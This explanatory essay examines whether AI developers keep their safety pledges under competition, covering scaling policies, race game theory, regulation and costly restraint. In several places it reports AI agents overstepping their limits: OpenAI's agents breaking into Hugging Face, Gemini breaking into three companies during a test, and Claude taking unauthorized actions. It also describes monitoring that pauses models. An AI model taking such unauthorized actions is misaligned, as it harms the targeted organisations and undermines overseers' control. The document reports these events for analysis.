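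These promises may already matter. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. The threshold requires AI progress to be twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had just reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but said they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97.

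Anthropic has also made it somewhat harder to use competitors as an excuse. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve a risk report alone. If marginal risk (the risk a developer's system adds to those that other developers' systems already pose) plays a major part in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. Anthropic must then also publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation.

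This gives the trust a veto it doesn't have through its board seats. But the officer in charge of the policy also interprets it where its meaning is unclear, and so may be the one who decides whether marginal risk played a major part. The board also needs only to consult the trust before amending the policy, so it could remove the veto without the trust's consent.

Anthropic also replaced the pledge with a public list of safety goals, which it doesn't treat as binding. It has met at least one of them early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had only "moderate confidence" that by January 2027 its own testers could match outside hackers at getting past its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. It met that goal in October 2026. Anthropic set the goal and graded the result itself, but the goal was specific enough that failure would have been embarrassing.

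### How other developers word it

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's second version, but they still allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards most of the way to the level of the least careful company in the industry. OpenAI has also admitted that it doesn't know what standards its rivals follow, so it would struggle to confirm rigorously that one of them lacked comparable safeguards.

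In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them. Anthropic did much the same a year later and attracted far more criticism, probably because, unlike Google, it had previously made a stronger promise.

Meta built a comparison with rivals into its definition of the most dangerous models. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reaches the top risk level, "critical", only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If people could already cause the same harm with another company's model, Meta's model wouldn't count as critical. Anthropic's 2023 footnote ruled out this reasoning.

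All four companies therefore ended up with commitments that depend on competitors. This is some evidence for the incentives reading of the strict claim, since the companies have very different owners, founders and stated purposes. But we would also expect it if the argument were correct.

### When marginal risk is small

Whether one developer's restraint helps depends partly on the kind of danger. Suppose three developers each offer a model that could help a terrorist make a weapon, and a terrorist who can't use one of them will use another. Withdrawing one model prevents no attacks. Each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, although this danger would disappear if all three withdrew their models.

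Now suppose the danger is that a developer loses control of its own model. If its rivals together have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe this way, and the developer independently has a 5% chance, the total risk is 33.5%. Stopping would reduce the total by 3.5 percentage points, most of the developer's own 5%. The excuse that others are doing it anyway is much weaker here, because each uncontrolled model is a separate source of danger.

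Anthropic could reply that its presence makes its rivals safer, because they copy its safeguards and use its research. In this example, it would have to cut their risk from 30% to about 26% to offset the risk it adds itself. If its presence also made them hurry, its safety influence would have to be larger. Nobody has measured either effect, and Anthropic's presence could easily raise or lower the overall risk.

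As with the company's finances, the effect on safety research depends largely on how long the pause lasts. During a three-month pause, Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, as it planned to do in 2023, and its researchers could keep working. After three years, they might have no access to the most advanced models. The claim that a careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research is plausible for the longer pause, but Anthropic's old pledge could have led to a pause of either length.

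### A game for two developers

Even if every developer would prefer a careful industry, each may be afraid to be careful alone. Suppose two developers must each choose to be careful or fast without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 4 | 0 |
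| Developer is fast | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival is careful. Being careful yields 4*p* on average, while being fast yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Being careful is therefore at least as good as being fast only if *p* is at least 2/3. If each developer expects the other to be careful, both will be careful and get 4. If each expects the other to be fast, both will be fast and get 2, although neither wants this result. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story in which hunters can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare.

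In this game, a promise to be careful if the rival is careful is easy to believe, because a developer that is sure its rival is careful gains nothing by breaking it, but becoming sure is difficult. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is careful. If the rival then passes an inspection that every careful developer passes, but that half of the fast ones also pass, the chance rises to exactly 2/3. So even a fairly crude inspection can be enough. Having more rivals makes it harder, if one fast developer is enough to spoil the result for everyone. With four rivals, each independently 90% likely to be careful, the chance that all of them are careful is about 65.6%, just below the 2/3 needed.

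Competition also gets in the way of inspection. Zinner notes that Anthropic kept METR from publishing some of what it had learned, including forecasts about future models, because the information could help other developers. The concern is reasonable, but the restriction denies rivals some of the evidence they would need before being careful themselves.

If the payoff for being fast against a careful rival rises from 3 to 5, the expected payoff from being fast becomes 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This is more than 4*p*, the expected payoff from being careful, for any possible *p*, so a developer does better by being fast even if its rival is certain to be careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A developer that cared only about its own payoff might still promise to be careful if its rival was, but it would break the promise once its rival was careful.

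Inspection can't solve this problem if the developers play only once. If they play repeatedly and can see what happened, each can threaten to be fast in every later round if the other cheats. A developer that cheats then gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, so cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. That is a modest requirement in most industries, but a developer that expects to win the race permanently may not expect another round.

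A law could change the payoffs directly. In the second game, a fine of more than 1 for being fast would make care the best response to a careful rival, turning the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A fine of more than 2 would make care the best response to any rival. These are expected fines, so an unenforced law would change neither game.

Concern for outsiders can have a similar effect. Suppose that being fast against a careful rival does 4 units of harm to outsiders, while being fast when the rival is already fast does no further harm. A developer that gives outsiders' interests a weight of 0.5 would value being fast against a careful rival at 3 instead of 5, which puts it back in the first game. It would still choose speed if it thought its rival was less than 2/3 likely to be careful. A developer that races may therefore still care about outsiders. We would learn much more about whether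 it does from how it behaved once it had good reason to trust its rivals.

Nobody knows which of these games AI developers are playing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated race between two companies in which each unsafe choice has a payoff 1.4 higher than a safe one, whatever the rival does. The only reason to be careful in this game is that unsafe choices raise the chance of a setback for the winner. So how tempted a developer is to go fast depends on how much of the harm it expects to suffer itself.

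*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that developers overestimate the value of winning. A company that wins by rushing is just as likely to lose control of its system as anyone else, and rivals may soon copy or steal what it built. If developers believed this, the 5 might shrink to a 3 even if the law stayed the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries and similarly finds that a high enough risk of catastrophe can lead to a situation it calls "Trust", in which both countries would rather pause together than race together, but each is afraid of pausing alone.

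Developers may also have different incentives. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity. If so, no promise or inspection by Anthropic would make those companies careful, though a law still could.

### Whether the argument is too convenient

Anthropic's argument implies that it should keep building the most capable models it can, which its shareholders would want anyway. In a 2016 essay, Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about effective altruism, warned people to be suspicious of this kind of convergence. He imagined an opera lover who says that donating to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When his friend replies that she cares more about human welfare, he decides that donating to the opera is the best way to support that too.

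Lewis argues that the best option by one standard is rarely the best by a very different standard, although it may be quite good. So when somebody says an option is best by both, they most likely chose it first and found the second reason later. Their conclusion may still be true, but the fact that they reached it is only weak evidence for it.

Suppose an outsider thinks a pause by Anthropic is equally likely to help or harm the world. If a pause would do harm, Anthropic will probably notice, and will decide against it 95% of the time. If a pause would help, Anthropic might still decide against it 70% of the time because the company has so much at stake. A decision against pausing should then raise the outsider's estimate that a pause would be harmful from 50% to only 58%. A decision to pause should make the outsider about 86% confident that pausing was right.

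Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the policy's history with the company's finances. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, twelve days after closing a $30 billion investment at a valuation of $380 billion. Tech Trenches doesn't claim that one caused the other. Anthropic was raising money so often that almost any date would have been close to a funding round. The growth in its valuation matters more than the timing, because it made a pause roughly a hundred times more expensive.

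Karnofsky has a stake in this question, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president. His main reply is that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. If admitting that a model was dangerous would require a pause, or protections nobody could build, staff would feel pressure to find that it wasn't dangerous. This fits the experiments on bias described earlier, and is a good argument for separating risk assessment from the decision about what to do. But it doesn't by itself justify dropping the pause, because Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by letting outsiders decide whether a model was dangerous.

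Karnofsky also thinks an early pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but says he can't specify them well enough to commit in advance. That is honest, but it means outsiders have to trust the company's judgement when it has the most to lose.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to accept it. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They preferred the third because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought the escape clause gave the company a reason to understate its marginal risk. They still worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without adding any transparency, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

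Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a more ambitious defence. He argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top" in which others copy its precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that when new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have told them, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice.

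There is some evidence for a race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies in all that have followed it. These companies may also have been responding to government pressure. How much the policies demanded mattered too, since a rival gives up much less by copying a document or a content filter than by copying a long delay. A race to the top should therefore work best for precautions that require little sacrifice.

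Amodei admits that although the strategy works better for the leading company, being ahead also speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is leading two races at once, one towards better precautions and another towards superintelligence. If even the best precautions anyone adopts are inadequate, as he believes, the improvement in precautions doesn't justify the faster race to superintelligence. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can to some extent lead on precautions without being ahead in the race to superintelligence. Suspicion of convergence should fall mainly on the claim that the world needs a careful developer in first place, which is harder to believe than the claim that it benefits from having one near the frontier.

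Anthropic had benefited from the old policy, whatever the merits of the new one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, and of making later agreements between developers or with governments harder to trust. He gives it credit for admitting the change before it mattered. Anthropic's defenders can point to the escape clause and to the first version's statement that the policy would evolve, but removing the duty to stop is a different kind of change from revising safety levels as tests improve. Mowshowitz regards what is left as a plan of action and advises people not to rely on it as a set of commitments.

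In the first game above, if this damage to trust lowered a rival's estimate of the chance that Anthropic would be careful from 70% to 60%, the rival's best choice would change from care to speed. But if the rival had never believed the pledge, Anthropic's withdrawal changed only the public's understanding.

The argument also has an inconvenient consequence for Anthropic. If one company can't be careful unless its competitors are, it should want a law that makes all of them careful. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to get such a law than its own argument implied it should.

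### Laws that bind every developer

California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the voluntary policies into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements.

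These laws make developers keep their promises but mostly let them choose what to promise. Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its plan if it publishes the change and its reasons, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge. A law that punishes only broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. In criticisms that appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says this framework is weaker than the voluntary policy and doesn't bind the company on the internal use of its models.

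The penalties are also small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. In the game, such a fine is close to zero, though the publicity from a lawsuit might hurt more.

The European rules go further. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers agree to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. This resembles Anthropic's original pledge but covers every company that signs. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025, but the AI Act behind it binds anyone who offers such models in Europe. Fines can be up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its recent revenue rate. But each developer proposes its own standard of acceptable risk, so much depends on whether European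 officials are willing to reject a lax one.

Amodei proposed stricter American rules at the end of November 2026, when, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported, he also revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists his five proposals:

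- Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- They would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

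The waiting period would matter most if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Suppose a developer needs 120 days to produce each generation of models and can't start on the next until the wait is over. A 60-day wait would cut its output from about three generations a year to two. If AI shortened production to ten days, the same wait would cut output from about 36 generations a year to five. Because the wait would apply to every American developer, none would fall behind another by observing it.

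Amodei also wants federal law to set mainly a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says obeying it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. His position is more demanding than an earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic, which would have overridden a good deal of state law.

Some critics think Amodei is asking for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, whereas Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. Others suspect him of asking for too much. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would hold back its competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders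 sincerely believe in the danger.

A leading company, sincere or not, can gain from a rule that slows everyone equally, because it keeps its lead. Here again, Anthropic's interests match its view of the overall good. This match is less suspicious than the one in the argument against pausing, because even selfish developers in the game should want a law that makes both of them careful. They would get 4 each under that law, compared with 2 each when both are fast. The details of a rule deserve more suspicion than the general idea. For instance, requiring expensive tests of small companies that pose little danger would help large developers without making anyone much safer.

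Anthropic's rivals have shown at least some support for common rules. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Altman agreed and promised to let in independent evaluators, while Musk wrote only that "Dario is right". Altman's promise is more informative than Musk's remark because outsiders can check whether the evaluators arrive and what they are allowed to see.

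American law can't bind developers in China, and an agreement between the two countries would need its own inspections. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's idea of a speed limit with arms control. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from a distance, but allowed underground tests, which they couldn't. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. From the outside, a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside could tell the difference, but each government would have to admit people the other trusted.

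## Whether AI developers have acted against their own interests

Until inspectors can look inside AI companies, outsiders have to judge developers mostly by their public record. An act is evidence of a company's motives only if a company that cared less about the public wouldn't have done it, so the most useful cases are those where a developer gave something up. These cases are rare, so researchers who want to compare many companies have to use broader measures.

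### Scoring the companies

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on testing, security and openness, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

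The average score was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 companies scored zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government. But every company described what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

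This looks like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose members seem to have kept the part of their promise that served them. But the low score for security doesn't fit that explanation, because a developer benefits from stopping thieves from copying its model weights, its most valuable asset. Some companies probably guard their weights well and say little about it. The low score for reporting flaws is harder to excuse, since a reward that nobody has heard of won't attract reports.

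A company can also score well without restraining itself. Suppose two developers each find that their model could help someone make a biological weapon. One publishes the finding and releases the model anyway, while the other cancels its model without publishing the finding. The first would score better on reporting. The study also doesn't estimate what companies would have done without the commitments, and it gave credit for good steps even when a company's other actions undercut them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

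The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence from before June 3, 2026. One area was existential safety, meaning how well a company is preparing for the risk that AI destroys humanity or escapes human control.

| Company | White House commitments met by end of 2024 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Existential safety |
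|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (all of Google) | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | F |

The index comes closer to measuring restraint, because its reviewers also considered whether companies had kept to their own policies. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this finding as the main news. The reviewers also thought reassuring statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match those companies' commercial conduct and lobbying.

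But the reviewers relied on public documents and on a survey that four of the nine companies didn't answer. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it had to assume companies' official reports were truthful. Each reviewer also decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, and one reviewer leads Encode, which has criticised developers' lobbying. The French company Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach of letting users download and modify its models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

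Both scorecards are useful for comparing companies' openness, but neither measures what a company gave up. A high score could therefore come from concern for outsiders or from a good compliance department.

### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 is a better test, because the Pentagon had publicly threatened the company before it refused. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

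Anthropic lost the contract. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon the same evening. It said its terms contained similar protections. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later conceded that the timing had looked opportunistic. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked much of the government's action against Anthropic.

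The contract was a small loss. Anthropic's revenue was then about $14 billion a year, so the contract would have added only about 1.4% even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in one year. The label was a much greater threat because defence contractors might also have had to stop using Claude. Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue.

Some benefits offset these losses. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* cites an Axios report that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the refusal. Some of the company's staff might also have left if it had given in. But Anthropic couldn't have counted on new customers, and most of its revenue came from businesses, some of which sold to the Pentagon. A company that cared only about money would probably have looked harder for wording both sides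 could accept, as OpenAI did within hours.

So the refusal is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will risk a large loss for a principle. It is less clear how far the principle extends to outsiders, since the surveillance exception protected Americans. According to NDTV, media reports suggest that the American government used Anthropic's technology in military operations in Venezuela and Iran. The Future of Life Institute reports that when an interviewer asked Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He added that the use didn't violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

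On February 24, two days before it publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause. Within a week, the same managers, with the same investors, gave up a general promise and kept two specific ones. These decisions are hard to reconcile with either the view that the company always follows its financial interest or the view that it never does.

### Models that developers held back

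Amodei answered a critic in October 2026 by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that one was delaying the general release of its Mythos models. Anthropic had the models in February but let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them until June, when it had stronger protections against hacking and made them generally available. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

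Mythos posed a real danger. The Future of Life Institute reports that it found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and could write programs to exploit them for less than $50 a run. If Anthropic had released it, attackers could have used it for a wave of break-ins, and the company could have faced lawsuits. A very large model is also expensive to run, so a company short of computing power may prefer to start with a few customers. The company also gets very good publicity from news that its model was too dangerous to sell.

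The government might also have intervened if Anthropic had gone ahead. When Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, in June, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model within days. The restrictions on its models lasted until June 30. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its choice dictated by circumstances that outsiders can't easily see. The Mythos delay seems to be a mixture of these. Fear of liability can explain why Anthropic waited for some protection, but it doesn't explain the full four months as easily, since Anthropic's lead was worth most at the beginning. By October, Anthropic was reporting that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

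Anthropic also stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, which Amodei estimates lost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. He thinks the policy keeps powerful AI from an authoritarian state. The policy also pleases the US government and makes it harder for Chinese rivals to copy Claude by training on its answers. A purely commercial company might well have done the same, although other American developers had looser restrictions at the time.

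OpenAI is a similar case. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Two months earlier, it had admitted that its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another such incident could have been ruinous, so self-interest alone could explain the halt. By mid-November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that the delay was short.

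OpenAI still listened to its researchers. A company with badly biased judgement would have found reasons to dismiss them, especially with a finished product ready to release. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against the judgement reading than against the incentives reading.

Both companies also spent money on precautions in 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security targets before returning to its old work. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began moving the engineers in April, months before either company disclosed a break-in. It also reports that OpenAI installed tools meant to alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by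 a model, and to pause the model if the staff couldn't resolve the problem in that time. These measures took staff and time away from products, but both companies also needed them to prevent break-ins.

### What Anthropic paused in November

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei announced that the company was delaying its newest models. News reports gave conflicting accounts of the delay because he had announced several measures, each with its own conditions.

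| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | When the delay ends |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | No date given | When Anthropic has improved the filters that detect misuse |
| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | No date given | After more testing and stronger monitoring |
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | When Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security work |
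| Use of each newly trained model in AI research | 14 days, as a trial | Automatically |

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* make clear that the six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applied it to the model's public release instead. The release pause had already begun and could last less or more than six weeks. Anthropic didn't withdraw any existing models, and it had updated its best ones shortly before.

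Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic would use the time to make its weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, which roughly means making a model behave as its developers intend. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, and that dozens had moved earlier.

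Amodei argued that six weeks is a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. As a rough illustration, if starting six weeks late cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue for six weeks, it would lose nearly $0.8 billion at its recent rate of about $67 billion a year. If Anthropic thought the delay would reduce the expected harm to outsiders by $10 billion, it would need to give their interests only about 0.08 times the weight of its own to find the delay worthwhile. The real figures could be very different, but a company can make this kind of sacrifice without being close to impartial.

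Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, and each founder's stake gained about $3.5 billion on paper, most of it pledged to charity. The delay can't have alarmed shareholders very much, but the rise doesn't prove that it was profitable. The share price had been volatile since the listing, and Nolan mentions rumours that weekend of a breakthrough by Anthropic in defeating encryption, which may have impressed investors more than the essay did.

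The announcement also came at a convenient time. Anthropic had already collected $81 billion from the share sale, so it no longer had to worry about frightening off buyers. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. A visible delay might calm these critics and help with recruitment, and it would support Amodei's campaign for a law that would also slow his competitors.

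Even so, six weeks lost at the start of a training run are hard to make up, and Anthropic could have published the essay without delaying anything. According to Quartz (2026), it had argued in June against a pause by a single developer because it would only change who was in the lead. The delay shows that a leading developer can manage a wait of a few weeks by itself, but it doesn't contradict the June argument, which concerned much longer pauses.

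Amodei's proposed law has a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is trying 14 days on its own. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition limits Anthropic.

Outsiders should eventually be able to check whether the delay happened. CyberScoop reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. They could confirm that pretraining didn't start before January, but Anthropic alone decides whether it has made enough progress to begin.

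### The cryptography that two rivals kept secret

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* didn't name the algorithms or explain the methods. The companies said that they had told the American government first, that the public faced no immediate threat, and that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. They also brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

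Researchers normally publish a discovery like this as fast as they can, because whoever publishes first gets the credit. Each company gave up the chance to publish before the other. But both still got much of the prestige without publishing a proof. It is now public that their models can do this, and The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

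Both companies also had strong self-interested reasons for secrecy. They rely on ordinary cryptography to protect their customers' data and their own models, and publishing a method of attack could have led to enormous lawsuits. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked the companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team. They did not announce a pause in their statement, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

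Almost any sensible company would have kept these methods secret, so the statement is weak evidence of either company's concern for outsiders. It is more interesting as an example of cooperation, because two fierce competitors with similar discoveries both withheld them, at least for now, and agreed on what to tell the public. This was easier than agreeing to slow down AI, because neither company could make much money by publishing an attack on its own customers.

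Secrecy harms outsiders too. A small bank can't tell which of its systems are at risk. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure, warned against slowing the research because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside a few companies or one country.

### Google's earlier sacrifices

Google DeepMind offers no equally clear example from 2026. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause in frontier development. But the Future of Life Institute points out that every leading developer's support for a pause depends on its competitors stopping too, under conditions outsiders can verify.

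Google's most generous act is probably the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In 2022 DeepMind made predictions for about 200 million proteins free to everyone, though it could have charged drug companies for at least some of them. The release also brought DeepMind prestige and helped it recruit scientists, and a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, uses later versions of the technology commercially. But outsiders still received something very valuable, which counts against the claim that Google ignores everyone except its shareholders. It doesn't show that Google would hold back a profitable product.

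Google gave up some military business in 2018. After thousands of employees protested, it decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage, and it promised not to build AI for weapons. That autumn it also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles and partly because it lacked some of the required security certificates. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons promise, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to protect national security.

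Google's sacrifice in 2018 was a poor guide to what it would do seven years later. By then its staff had less power and defence work had become more valuable. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms may be just as temporary, and an outsider who relies on it would need to keep checking whether Anthropic's reasons still hold.

Google has also been slow to publish bad news. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and announced three similar break-ins in July, nine days after OpenAI announced the break-in at Hugging Face. Reporters didn't force Anthropic's disclosure in the same way, but the company had good reason to expect questions after OpenAI's announcement.

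### What developers asked lawmakers for

Lobbying is a useful test because a developer that can't be careful unless its competitors are too should want a good law that binds them all. If it opposes such a law, competition no longer justifies its lack of care.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would drive companies out of California and that the federal government should regulate such dangers. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that reduced the state's power to act before a disaster, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although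 it would have applied to his company xAI.

OpenAI's argument for federal rather than state regulation could have been sincere, since fifty different state laws would be a nuisance and Congress can regulate the whole country. But in March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government, and Google also asked for federal rules to override state ones. Neither company proposed federal duties as strict as those in SB 1047. These proposals fit an interest in weaker regulation better than a preference for national rules.

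When Republicans in Congress tried to ban state AI regulation for ten years without replacing it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized the plan in the New York Times. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Anthropic also backed SB 53, the milder law that California passed after the veto of SB 1047. These positions could have damaged Anthropic's relations with the White House, but they could also have helped the company, because it already published most of the documents that SB 53 requires.

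New York's RAISE Act faced similar resistance from the industry. The governor had it rewritten to resemble California's law before signing it in December 2025, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was meanwhile a leading donor to Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that campaigned against the bill's author, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. Brockman gave the money personally, so OpenAI can say it wasn't responsible. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours regulation.

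Anthropic's record became less consistent in autumn 2026, when its draft bill to override many state laws leaked. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the company's response to the criticism was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei replied with a list of nine costly decisions. According to Constantin, Amodei called Calvin's comments constructive and honest and admitted that the company could have handled some of them better. In his November essay, Amodei then took the opposite position on state laws.

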